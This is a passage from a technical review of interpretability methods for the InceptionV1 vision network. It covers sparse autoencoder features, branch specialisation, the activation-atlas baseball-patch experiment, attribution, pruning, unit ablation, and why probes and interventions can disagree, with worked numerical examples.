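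A simplified case shows why a larger penalty would do this. Suppose left curves activate unit 359 and a second unit, while right curves activate unit 359 and a third unit. If the SAE has a double-curve feature for unit 359 and separate features for the other two units, a left curve (1, 1, 0) takes two features of strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. With a single direction for left curves, (0.71, 0.71, 0), it takes one feature of strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The difference grows with λ, so a larger λ favors separate directions for left and right curves more strongly.

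This fits the idea that unit 359 holds two features in superposition. But the penalty would favour the split even if later layers always treated the two curves as one feature, because the SAE's loss depends only on mixed3b. Finding out how later layers use the curves would require examining those layers' weights or intervening.

Gorton calls the paper a very early report. It relies on examples, which Gorton believes are representative but doesn't try to defend systematically. It doesn't report how many of the roughly 2,900 features are interpretable or how accurately the SAEs reconstruct the activations.

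### Do features stay within one branch?

*Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) showed that similar units are often found in the same branch, which was part of the reason for training on single branches. All 30 curve-related units in mixed3b, including those for circles and spirals, are in its 5×5 branch, which has 96 of the layer's 480 units. In mixed3a, all nine units that distinguish black-and-white from colour are in the 5×5 branch, which has 32 of 256 units. If units were assigned to branches at random, the probability of such a grouping would be below 1 in 10²⁰ for the curve-related units and below 1 in 10⁸ for the black-and-white units.

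Voss and colleagues suggest that training reinforces small initial differences, because the first half of a branch learns features that the second half can use, and the second half learns to use what the first half provides. Filter size alone can't explain the specialisation. The 5×5 branch has the largest filters, but the 5×5 branches of mixed3a and mixed3b specialise in different things, even though the two layers are neighbours with similar features. AlexNet's first layers show a similar division between two branches with no difference in filter size. One branch contains mostly black-and-white edge detectors and the other contains colour detectors, and the same division appears when researchers retrain the network.

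Gorton also assumed that each feature would lie within the branch best suited to it. An SAE trained on all of mixed3b showed that this was wrong. The most concentrated feature had about 80% of its positive weights on the 5×5 branch, others had almost none there, and many seemed to be spread over several branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated. Gorton added a correction to the paper, noting that the features already found remain valid but that single-branch SAEs miss others. The new curve detectors do seem to exist, though their directions may extend into other branches.

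In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) extended the search to mixed4a through mixed4e. Each SAE covered a whole layer, had 16 times as many features as the layer had units, and kept only the 32 strongest features at each position. The mixed4a SAE would have 8,192 features.

Bozoukov describes the 5×5 branches as follows:

| Layer | Typical features in the 5×5 branch |
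|---|---|
| mixed4a | complex geometric shapes |
| mixed4b, mixed4c | animals in particular positions or facing a particular way |
| mixed4d, mixed4e | particular kinds of animal, such as dog breeds |

Colour features in mixed4d tended to have much of their weight on the 1×1 branch instead. The result for mixed4a agrees with an earlier guess by Voss and colleagues, who lacked a full classification of that layer's units. Bozoukov also traced connections from features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b to an animal-face feature in mixed4c, and from there to features for white fur and dogs' legs in mixed4d.

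The evidence for specialisation is weaker here than in the 2021 study, because Bozoukov gives examples instead of a full count. So many ImageNet classes are animals that every branch may have many animal features. The measure of concentration is also hard to interpret. Bozoukov considers the animal feature in mixed4c specialised because about 40% of its norm is on the 5×5 branch, which has 64 of the layer's 512 units. If this percentage is a ratio of vector lengths, a feature spread evenly over all units would have √(64/512), or about 35%, of its norm on that branch.

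### The last module and families of rotated features

In a 2024 blog post, Gorton explored mixed5b, the layer where single units are hardest to interpret. According to Bozoukov, a sparse autoencoder found interpretable features in the layer's polysemantic units, and Gorton traced a circuit from mixed5a to those features. If this holds for more than a few examples, mixed5b is more orderly than it appears from its single units.

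An ordinary SAE doesn't show how its features are related, so a researcher still has to notice that 20 of them detect the same curve at different angles. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) built these relationships into the training for mixed3b. A group crosscoder receives the activation vector for one position in a photograph and predicts the vectors for the same position in 32 versions of it, made from 16 rotations and their mirror images. Each feature's decoder vector therefore has 32 blocks, one for each version.

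Comparing the blocks shows a feature's symmetry. The blocks for a line feature match at 180 degrees, because a line looks the same after half a turn, while those for a curve match only after a full turn. The crosscoder also allows two features to be compared by taking the highest cosine similarity across all 32 transformations, so two curve detectors at different angles count as closely related. With this measure, the features formed clusters that largely matched the families from the 2020 survey.

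Gorton reports that the clusters are clearer than those from an ordinary SAE on the same layer. But Gorton compared the ordinary SAE's features without trying any rotations, so some of the improvement may come from the similarity measure rather than the crosscoder. Gorton describes a way to apply the same measure to an ordinary SAE but gives no results for it.

### SAE features and probes in newer networks

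Nobody seems to have compared SAE directions with probe directions in InceptionV1. It would be simple to check whether the CAV for "striped" lies close to any SAE feature at mixed4c. The CAV would have to be fitted to activations at single positions, because Kim and colleagues' CAVs have separate weights for each position, while an SAE uses the same directions at every position.

Researchers have used probes to test how much information SAEs keep in newer networks. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) fits linear probes for 100 image classes to the original activations and to the strengths of the SAE's features. Every probe was more than 90% accurate with activations from BLIP, a model trained on images and text, and most were more than 85% accurate with those from CLIP, a similar model. These SAEs therefore kept most of the information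 needed to tell the classes apart. But a probe can combine thousands of features, so the result doesn't show that any single feature corresponds to a class.

A stricter test allows only one or a few features per label. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) matches each labelled concept to the direction that detects it best on a validation set. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) selects features using 50 images per category, then tests them on datasets of objects, scenes, food, textures and facial expressions. Both use labels only after the SAE has found its directions. Separate test images are essential because some of the thousands of features will match a label by chance.

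Good scores on such tests don't necessarily mean that training found the right directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with ones whose decoder directions stay frozen, using the language model Gemma 2. The frozen version explained 43% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for the ordinary one, but their scores for predicting labels from a single feature were close, at 0.67 and 0.72. The frozen version may have done so well because its encoder was still trained.

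The same paper compares trained and completely random SAEs on CLIP by looking at the photographs that activate their features. Some trained features in two of the four layers were clearer than the random ones, but many in the other two were hard to interpret. The difference was "not always sharp". Gorton and Bozoukov report no such comparison for InceptionV1, where it would serve the same purpose as probing an untrained network.

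### Are the features in the network or in the method?

An SAE's features depend on its size, its sparsity setting and its random starting weights. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* notes that there is no consensus on the size and sparsity to use for vision transformers. It reports trying a range of settings and choosing SAEs that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained. That threshold rules out very poor reconstructions, but many different sets of directions could meet it. On random starting weights, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's 2025 paper, "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features".

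SAEs would naturally differ somewhat in the curve detectors they find, because orientation is continuous. Ten detectors spaced 36 degrees apart and 20 spaced 18 degrees apart can both cover the full circle. Gorton mentions evidence that the curve features in InceptionV1 form a continuous family. If they do, the new detectors show that mixed3b represents the orientations in the gaps, but the number of detectors may depend more on the SAE than on InceptionV1. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) examines how well SAEs represent continuous families in general.

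A second objection is that nobody has a list of the true features to check an SAE against. Labelled datasets help only with concepts that people thought to label, and *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) finds that existing datasets leave a gap for complex images. A feature with no matching label could be an error or something unexpected, like the high-low frequency detectors.

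SAE features can be useful without being the only correct set. In a study of vision transformers, they were easier for people to interpret than single units and better explained the networks' outputs. In the transformer trained to classify ImageNet, small circuits of SAE features preserved 94% of the class score, averaged over different circuit sizes, compared with 61% for circuits of units and 30% for randomly chosen features. This comparison doesn't depend on anyone's labels for the features, but it hasn't been made for InceptionV1.

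Another reply is to treat each interpretation as a hypothesis and test it with controlled experiments, as Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) do in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*. Gorton's drawn curves are a simple example. No list of InceptionV1's true features exists, but the angle of a drawn curve is known exactly, so anyone can check whether a supposed curve detector responds to curves at the expected angles.

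## What happens when InceptionV1's inputs or units are changed?

Sparse autoencoders, like probes and pictures, describe what a layer's activations contain. To find out how the network uses those activations, a researcher has to change something and measure the effect. One team used a map of InceptionV1's activations to predict that pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale would make the network classify it as a great white shark. Patches of this kind worked in about two out of five photographs. The main studies that remove single units used other networks, such as AlexNet and ResNet. In those networks, removing one unit hardly affects overall accuracy but can greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes.

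### Four kinds of intervention

| Intervention | What changes | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the image | pixels, for example by covering or pasting an object | class scores or a unit's activation | an edit of the same size that shouldn't matter |
| Ablating a unit | one unit's activation at every position | accuracy on each class | ablating other units or random directions |
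| Pruning connections | many weights, which become zero | how closely a chosen unit keeps its original responses | removing as many weights at random, or the smallest ones |
| Adding a direction | a layer's activations, h′ = h + αd | class scores as α grows | random directions of the same length |

The comparison matters because almost any change has some effect. If covering a car's wheels lowers the score for "car", covering an equally large piece of road shows how much of the drop comes simply from covering part of the image.

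Editing an image affects every layer, so it can show that wheels matter but not which units carry the information. Ablation locates the effect in particular units, but it may produce a combination of activations that no photograph would.

### A baseball next to a whale

In 2019, Google Research and OpenAI published the activation atlas, which maps a whole layer in pictures. The team ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and kept the activation vector from one random position in each. An algorithm arranged the vectors on a plane, with similar ones close together. The team then divided the plane into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell and generated a picture for each average.

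To compare two classes, the team estimated how much each activation vector raised one class's score relative to the other's, and sorted the pictures by that estimate. When they compared grey whales with great white sharks, one picture on the shark side looked like a baseball. The same detector seemed to respond to the red stitching on a ball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

If so, adding a baseball to a picture of a grey whale should raise the score for great white shark. A small baseball changed the network's top answer to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". The team found two more examples in the same way. A round, shiny metal object shifted the network from "snorkel" towards "scuba diver", apparently because a detector for steam locomotives also responds to air tanks. Noodles shifted it from "frying pan" towards "wok", though less strongly.

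The team then tried ten patches for each pair on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches changed the answer to the predicted class in about 40% of photographs. This rose to about 50% when the team picked the best of the four corners and the best patch size. The 40% figure is the better estimate of how well the predictions worked, because the team chose the settings for the 50% figure after seeing the results.

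A patch also covers part of the photograph, so the team compared each one with a patch of random noise. This controls for hiding part of the whale, but not for adding an object. Whales and sharks look alike, so any distracting object might change the model's answer from one to the other. A better control would have been to paste in objects that the atlas did not connect with sharks, such as a clock or an apple.

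The team points out that not every pair of classes has such a patch, that it tested only one network, and that patches designed by optimisation fool networks far more reliably. The result is still good evidence for the atlas, because people devised these patches by interpreting the network, and their predictions could easily have been wrong.

The baseball's effect is weaker evidence for the explanation involving teeth and stitching, because a baseball also activates units that respond to round things, white things and perhaps sports. To show that one shared detector is responsible, someone would have to remove its direction from the activations and check that the baseball no longer has the same effect.

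### Estimating an ablation from the gradient

The atlas estimates the influence of activations on class scores with a method from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. If a unit has activation a and the class score is y, its attribution is its activation multiplied by the gradient:

y(a) − y(0) ≈ a × ∂y/∂a

The left side is the effect of setting the unit to zero. The right side is what that effect would be if the score kept changing at its current rate as the activation fell to zero. For example, a unit with an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.5 has an attribution of 1.5. One backward pass gives the gradients for a whole layer, whereas ablating 512 units one by one takes 512 runs.

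The estimate is exact when y is a linear function of a, as it is between mixed5b and the class scores. Earlier in the network there are ReLUs in between, and these can make it badly wrong. Suppose a later unit computes

y = max(0, a − 2)

and a = 3, so y = 1. The gradient is 1 and the attribution is 3, but removing a lowers y only from 1 to 0. The estimate is three times too large because y stops falling once a drops below 2.

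Attribution can also underestimate a unit's effect. If y = max(0, 2 − a) and a = 3, then y and its gradient are both zero, so the attribution is zero. But setting a to zero raises y to 2. Attribution can therefore miss a unit that completely suppresses another one, as the units for left-facing dog heads may do to those for right-facing heads.

Interactions between units can also make their attributions add up to more than the score. Suppose the score is y = max(0, p + q − 1), with p = q = 1. The score is then 1, but p and q each have an attribution of 1, for a total of 2. With actual ablation, the credit depends on the order of removal. Whichever unit is removed first gets all the credit, because removing it takes the score to zero and removing the other then changes nothing.

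*Building Blocks* acknowledges this dependence on order. Its authors didn't think it dominated their results, because in their experience attributions from high-level features were much more consistent than those from pixels. They considered attribution between neighbouring layers safe because the mapping is essentially linear. In InceptionV1 the mapping is only approximately linear, because the 3×3 and 5×5 branches have an extra ReLU.

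They also changed the gradient when mapping which positions mattered. To reduce the noise from max pooling, they shared its gradient among the positions in proportion to their activations. The resulting maps are smoother but no longer show the network's exact gradient. Attribution is probably best used to choose which units to ablate, and ablating them then tests the attribution.

### How many connections does one unit need?

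Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, used the same approximation to decide which connections could be removed while preserving a unit's response. Their method searches for a small part of the trained network that already imitates the unit, without retraining it afterwards, whereas the curve detectors imitated a unit with hand-written weights.

Each connection here is a kernel, the small grid of weights from one channel to another. The method scores a kernel as

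S = average over positions of |a × ∂f/∂a|

where a is the kernel's contribution at one position and f measures the response of the unit to be preserved. It adds up the scores over many photographs, keeps the kernels with the highest totals and sets the others to zero.

Hamblin and colleagues pruned the kernels that could affect each of 60 randomly chosen units in several networks, including AlexNet, VGG11, Inception and ResNet18. They kept between 99% and 0.1% of the kernels and correlated each unit's responses to 2,000 ImageNet photographs before and after pruning. Choosing kernels by gradient-based scores preserved these responses better than keeping the kernels with the largest weights, which shows that large weights are an unreliable guide to what matters for a particular unit.

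The Inception results appear only as a curve, so the clearest figures come from AlexNet. One version of AlexNet was trained further to push whole kernels towards zero, which lowered its accuracy from 56.6% to 53.0%. In this version, all 896 units in the last three convolutional layers kept a correlation above 0.99 when half of their kernels remained. When 20% or fewer remained, some units still did well and others failed.

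In the most extreme example, a unit in AlexNet's third convolutional layer depended on 12,864 kernels, but 13 of them were enough to produce responses highly correlated with the original ones. This small circuit responded mainly to a magenta dot on the right, although the unit's original picture suggested something far more complicated.

Few units can be reduced this much. In the specially trained AlexNet, 81% of the circuits had no path from the image to the unit when 0.1% of the kernels were left, compared with 6% when 1% were left.

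The test is also lenient, because correlation ignores scale. If a unit's activations are 2, 4 and 6 and the pruned circuit gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the correlation is perfect, but the next layer receives only a tenth of the signal. Hamblin and colleagues appear to have used the same photographs to choose the kernels and to test them. A better test would use new photographs, put the pruned circuit's output back into the full network, and measure whether the network still classifies the photographs correctly.

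Pruning can also help explain polysemantic units. One unit in AlexNet's fifth layer responds to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. If the two have something in common that people overlook, the same connections should produce both responses. Hamblin and colleagues pruned the network once for the terriers and once for the cylinders. Each circuit still responded to the images it was pruned for after it had stopped responding to the others. The two circuits seemed to share their first-layer kernels and to diverge in later layers.

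As a control, the researchers mixed the terriers and cylinders, split them at random into two halves and pruned the network for each half. The resulting circuits overlapped heavily and preserved the responses to both halves about equally well. Two mostly separate computations therefore probably lead to the same unit. Repeating the experiment on unit 55 of mixed4e would show whether separate computations also produce its responses to cats and cars.

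### Removing selective units

A unit that responds to cats but not to other images seems like an obvious place to start explaining a network. Meta AI (2020) calls this preference class selectivity and attributes its popularity partly to how easy it is to understand. If a network relied mainly on such units, removing them should hurt its performance more than removing others.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this on a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They measured selectivity as

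selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its preferred class and μ_rest its average for all the others. A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8.

A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. The rank correlation between selectivity and the damage from ablation was 0.10 for the digit network. For the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.43, mostly because of the early layers, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage. In the ResNet-50, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying selective units, or optimising images for single units, might be misleading. If they were right, much of the work on InceptionV1 would be undermined.

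But they measured damage over all classes together. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured it for each class separately, in AlexNet and ResNet18. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of places, they removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing another unit, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points.

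Such losses barely change overall accuracy because it averages over many classes. A fall of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by 0.06 points. InceptionV1 has 1,000 classes, so if removing a unit made one class unrecognisable and left the others unaffected, overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 points.

In AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues confirmed Morcos and colleagues' finding that removing selective units lowers overall accuracy less than removing other units. But removing them lowered accuracy more for the class they affected most. The two studies are therefore compatible, and the warning against studying selective units was too strong.

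The worst-affected of 365 classes will look bad after almost any ablation, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions as a comparison. They rotated the activations, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated back. In both AlexNet and ResNet18, removing units hurt the worst-affected class more than removing random directions did.

They also tested whether a unit's properties predict which class will be worst affected. A simple classifier, fitted to units from three copies of the AlexNet, chose the right class for about 39% of units in two other copies. Random guessing among the 365 classes would be right 0.3% of the time. A fairer baseline would always choose the class that is most often the worst affected, but it would probably still score far below 39%.

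Batch normalisation and dropout both spread information about classes over more units. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing a single unit there reduced accuracy on any one class much less than it did without dropout. Ablation results may therefore differ between the Distill version of InceptionV1 and the PyTorch version, which uses batch normalisation.

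Ablating units shows whether a trained network relies on them, but not whether it needed to learn them. A network that uses selective units might have performed just as well without them if training had discouraged selectivity. Testing this requires training new networks with a penalty on selectivity.

In InceptionV1, the damage from removing a unit should be measured class by class. For example, removing unit 447 of mixed4c should impair recognition of the car classes more than unrelated ones. Olah similarly removed a detector for right-facing heads and looked at the effect on animals facing right.

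### When another unit can take over

A small effect doesn't prove that a unit is unused. Suppose a class score is

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − p − q)

where p and q are two units that both respond to wheels. If both are 1, then y = 1. Removing either unit alone leaves y at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. Two single ablations would suggest that the network ignores wheels. The gradients are zero as well, so attribution would give the same wrong answer.

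*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports this kind of redundancy. Some units mattered for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none, and several units could represent the same feature. InceptionV1 is probably quite redundant too, at least for dogs, since it has several floppy-ear detectors and many other units for parts of dogs.

The obvious solution is to remove units in groups. In the AlexNet trained on places, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points on average after five removals and by more than 40 after ten, while removing random units made almost no difference. Some of this gap comes from picking the most damaging units, so the result should be checked on photographs that weren't used to pick them.

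When researchers choose a group of units by what the units seem to respond to, removing the group tests that interpretation. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) does this in a network that classifies scenes. For example, it removes a few units that detect snow, mountains, trees and houses to see how well the network still recognises ski resorts.

In *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Massidda and Bacciu automatically grouped units in AlexNet, ResNet and DenseNet. They linked units in different layers if the concepts that best matched them were related in WordNet, a database of word meanings. They describe the grouped units as pivotal for related classes.

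The same approach works for features found by sparse autoencoders, as the 2025 comparison of circuits in vision transformers showed.

### Adding a direction

Removing stripes from the activations tests whether they are necessary for the network's output, while adding the direction for stripes to the activations for a photograph of a horse tests whether they are enough to raise the score for zebra. If h is the original activation vector and d is the direction for stripes, a researcher can gradually increase α in h′ = h + αd and record how all the class scores change, whereas TCAV gives only the slope at α = 0.

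Tests that add a direction such as "striped" need a comparison with random directions, because a large enough step in any direction will disrupt a network. Morcos and colleagues showed this by adding random noise to every unit of their digit and CIFAR-10 networks, scaled to each unit's normal variation. Accuracy fell as the noise grew, and it fell faster in networks that had memorised wrong labels. If adding "striped" lowers the horse score, the cause might just be general damage. A rise in the zebra score that random directions of the same length don't produce would be more convincing.

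The size of the step also matters. If photographs of stripes never move the activations more than 5 along d, the result at α = 50 is weak evidence of how the network handles stripes. Because CAVs for the same concept can differ by about 70 degrees depending on which random photographs they are trained against, the experiment should use several CAVs.

### What should replace the missing activation?

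Setting a unit to zero to remove it still gives it a value, and that value may be unusual. The alternatives are to set the unit to its average over many photographs or to its value on another photograph.

Morcos and colleagues removed increasing numbers of units from their CIFAR-10 networks, setting each unit's activation to either zero or its average. Using zero did significantly less damage. They don't explain why, but the way a ReLU works suggests a reason. Suppose a unit is 0 at 90% of positions and 10 at the rest. Its average is 1, a value it never has. Setting it to 0 changes nothing at 90% of positions, whereas setting it to 1 adds a weak signal at each of them. Setting hundreds of units to their averages therefore gives the next layer weak evidence for hundreds of absent features.

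The average is still the constant with the lowest squared error, 9 here compared with 10 for zero. It may be the better choice for a unit that is active nearly everywhere, because the later layers have adapted to its usual level. A result that holds for only one of the two values is suspect.

Replacing a unit's activation with its value from another photograph gives the unit a value it can actually produce, but it can create strange combinations of activations, such as a strong response to wheels in the middle of a lake. The result also depends on which photograph is used, so the experiment should use many. In the example above, nine out of ten replacement values would be zero anyway.

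The effect of an ablation can also depend on details of the network. Zhou and colleagues set a unit's weights and bias to zero, while Morcos and colleagues fixed its activation directly. Both methods give zero after a plain ReLU. But the PyTorch version of InceptionV1 applies batch normalisation between the weights and the ReLU, which can turn the zeros into a positive constant. The Distill version uses local response normalisation, which damps units whose neighbours are active, so zeroing a unit just before this step increases its neighbours' activations.

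*What can activation patching tell us about adversarial examples* runs GoogLeNet on an image altered to make the network misclassify it, then replaces selected activations with those from an ordinary image. Replacing the activations of a single unit or circuit could restore the original classification, but which units worked depended on both the correct class and the wrong class that the attack aimed for.

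## Why can a probe and an intervention disagree?

A probe may detect a property almost perfectly in a layer even though later layers never use it. An intervention may also change the output in a way that seems to involve a property the network normally ignores. Disagreements can arise in at least four situations:

- Later layers ignore information that a probe can read.
- Later layers use information that a linear probe can't read.
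- Later layers use the information but can also get it from somewhere else.
- The intervention creates activations that no input would produce.

A layer with only two units is enough to illustrate all four, along with a more basic problem. The direction that best detects a feature often differs from the direction in which the activations move when the feature changes. None of the main experiments on these questions used InceptionV1, and many used language models.

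### A feature in two units

Let s be the strength of a feature, such as stripes, and let n be something unrelated that also varies, such as contrast. The two are independent, and each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The layer's units are

x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

A probe with weights w = (1, −1) computes x₁ − x₂ = s, so it measures stripes without error. The second unit contains no information about stripes, but the probe needs it to cancel the contrast in the first.

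Now suppose that the next layer reads only x₂, so its output is y = n. If an image becomes more striped and s rises by 1, the activations move by (1, 0) and y stays the same. The network doesn't use stripes. But a researcher who knows only the probe's direction would conclude that it does, whichever of these tests they chose:

- Adding w to the activations gives (x₁ + 1, x₂ − 1), which lowers y by 1.
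- Projecting w out means subtracting (s/2)w, because w has a squared length of 2. Both units then equal n + s/2, so y changes from n to n + s/2.
- In TCAV, the gradient of y is (0, 1), and its product with w is −1 for every image. The TCAV score is 0, which would mean that stripes always lower y.

The projection is meant to remove stripe information, but it introduces a correlation of 0.45 between stripes and y, which was unrelated to stripes before. It also leaves some stripe information in the layer, since a new probe could still explain 20% of the variance in s.

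### From the probe's weights to the feature's direction

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they train classifiers on recordings from many sensors. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example almost identical to the two units above, in which one sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier gives both sensors equally strong weights. A surgeon who used large weights to locate a brain function might therefore cut in the wrong place.

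Their solution is to calculate how the activations vary with the probe's output. Suppose the activations are x = as + ε, where a is the direction in which they move when s changes and ε is everything else. The probe's output, ŝ = w·x, estimates s. To find the entry of a for unit i, fit a straight line that predicts x_i from ŝ. Its slope is

a_i = cov(x_i, ŝ) / var(ŝ)

Because ŝ is a weighted sum of the units, its covariance with x_i is the sum of cov(x_i, x_j) × w_j over all units j. This is the i-th entry of Σw, where Σ is the table of covariances between units. So

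a = Σw / var(ŝ)

In the example, x₁ has a variance of 2, x₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The entries of Σw are 2 − 1 = 1 and 1 − 1 = 0, and var(ŝ) = 1, so a = (1, 0), which is the direction in which stripes move the activations.

Haufe and colleagues call w a filter and a a pattern. The filter is for measuring a feature and the pattern is for changing it. Adding a to the activations leaves y unchanged, as it should. To remove stripes, a researcher can measure them with w and subtract them along a:

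x − (w·x)a = (n, n)

This removes s and leaves y = n. Using a for both steps would set x₁ to zero and also delete the contrast it contained.

In another of their examples, two classes differ only in the first of two channels, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Its output correlates at 0.92 with the class, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second. The pattern is again proportional to (1, 0). Brain researchers still use the correction. For example, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it because raw weights can be large for sources that only help to cancel noise.

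However, the formula works only if the rest of the activations, ε, is uncorrelated with the feature. Suppose striped photographs also tend to have high contrast, so that s and n have a covariance of 0.5. The probe w = (1, −1) still computes s exactly, but the pattern is now (1.5, 0.5). Adding it raises y by 0.5, although stripes alone still have no effect on y. The pattern describes how striped photographs differ from others in the dataset, so it includes whatever usually accompanies stripes, just as a pattern for cars could include roads. Measuring the effect of stripes alone requires pairs of images that differ only in their stripes.

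### Pattern-based CAVs

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied the correction to concept activation vectors. They compute each activation's covariance with the concept label instead of the probe's output, then divide it by the label's variance. If the label is either present or absent, the resulting direction runs from the average activations without the concept to the average with it. Schmalwasser and colleagues later tried the same direction on InceptionV1 to save time.

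Pahde and colleagues tested their method on VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, not on InceptionV1. They controlled where the concepts appeared by printing timestamps on 1% of the melanoma photographs in a skin cancer dataset and brightening 20% of the images in one class of a hand X-ray dataset. They also generated images of artificial birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as the wings. Because they had each image with and without the concept, they could measure how the concept changed the activations.

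In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets, pattern-based CAVs were closer to this true direction than CAVs from a trained classifier, but the classifier was better at detecting whether an image contained the concept. This result is expected if filters are suited to measuring a concept and patterns to changing it.

The test of closeness favours the pattern, though, because Pahde and colleagues defined the true direction as the average difference between paired images. If a concept appears in images at random, subtracting the average for images without it from the average for images with it gives nearly the same result. The pattern's advantage could be smaller for natural photographs, in which concepts often appear together.

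They also tested how useful the directions were by measuring how far the TCAV scores were from 0.5. The score for the part that defines a bird's class should be far from 0.5, because the networks had to use that part. Pattern-based CAVs gave the greatest possible distance in all three networks, while classifier-based CAVs did so only in ResNet18. But this distance ignores the sign of the effect, so a CAV would also do well if it wrongly indicated that wings lower the score of a class defined by wings.

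In the most practical test, Pahde and colleagues retrained the networks to be less sensitive to a CAV's direction. On skin photographs with timestamps, 62% of VGG16's pixel importance initially fell on the timestamp. Retraining with the pattern direction reduced this to 26%, compared with 54–60% for classifier directions. When every test photograph had a timestamp, retraining raised ResNet18's accuracy from 54% to 73% with the pattern direction and to at most 60% with a classifier direction.

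The correction also lowered ResNet18's accuracy on skin photographs without timestamps from 84% to 76%. On the X-rays, one of the classifiers did better than the pattern (74% compared with 67%). The evidence supports using patterns to change activations, but a pattern can still include other useful information that correlates with the concept.

The original TCAV experiments on InceptionV1 took their directions from trained classifiers, so those directions may have included weights that only cancel other signals. This probably doesn't explain the main results, because Schmalwasser and colleagues reached the same conclusions about zebras and fire engines using directions computed by subtracting averages.

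### Information that later layers ignore

A better direction won't make the probe and the intervention agree if the network doesn't use the feature at all, as when y = x₂. Trained networks often contain features they don't use.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2021) trained language networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In some versions of the task, a property such as verb tense couldn't help with the answer. Probes still detected the property with accuracy well above chance, and much of the information seemed to come from the word representations the networks started with.

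In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from BERT, a language model, and measured how much worse it became at predicting missing words. A probe's accuracy for a property poorly predicted how much removing that property hurt BERT's performance.

Hermann and Lampinen's *What Shapes Feature Representations?* (2020) reports a similar result in vision networks other than InceptionV1. They trained networks on artificial images in which several properties, such as shape and colour, could each determine the label. Training made the relevant property easier to decode but only partly suppressed the others. A property can therefore remain decodable because an untrained network already preserves it.

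In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether training models on images as well as text affects how they solve text-only problems. For each model, they found the direction between its average activations for text and for images, then removed that direction while the model worked on logic tasks and on spatial tasks, such as following instructions to move around a grid. The effect was selective in Chameleon-7B, where accuracy fell by 27.6 percentage points on the navigation task but rose by 5.6 points on a logic task.

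BAGEL, another of the models, has one path for generating images and another for understanding them. Partly removing the direction for the generation path reduced accuracy on spatial tasks by 16.8 points more than on logic tasks. Doing the same with the direction for the understanding path had no significant selective effect, even though a probe on that path could tell navigation prompts from logic prompts with at least 99.9% accuracy at every layer.

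The two kinds of prompt use different words, so the probe may have reached this near-perfect score partly by detecting wording. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a second probe only on navigation prompts, to predict whether the route ends ahead of the starting point or behind it. This probe reached 82.5% accuracy, compared with 67% for always choosing the more common answer. BAGEL's activations contain some spatial information, but a probe can't recover it nearly as accurately as the first score suggests.

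BAGEL may still use this information despite the lack of a selective effect. When Zhang and colleagues removed 16 directions from the understanding path instead of one, accuracy fell by 19.7 points on spatial tasks and by 32.3 points on the others. Spatial information may share directions with something that all the tasks need. The removed directions separate text from images, and a probe for the end of the route may rely on different ones. The information can be read with a probe, but nobody has found a selective intervention for it.

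Emu3's results could reflect unused information, but they have other possible explanations. A probe predicted whether the route ended ahead or behind with 90.4% accuracy, while the model answered only 12–18% of the navigation questions correctly. Guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so part of the problem may be the form of the model's answers. The probe also worked best at the first layer, so it may have picked up the words in the instructions rather than a position that the model had worked out.

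### Information a linear probe can't read

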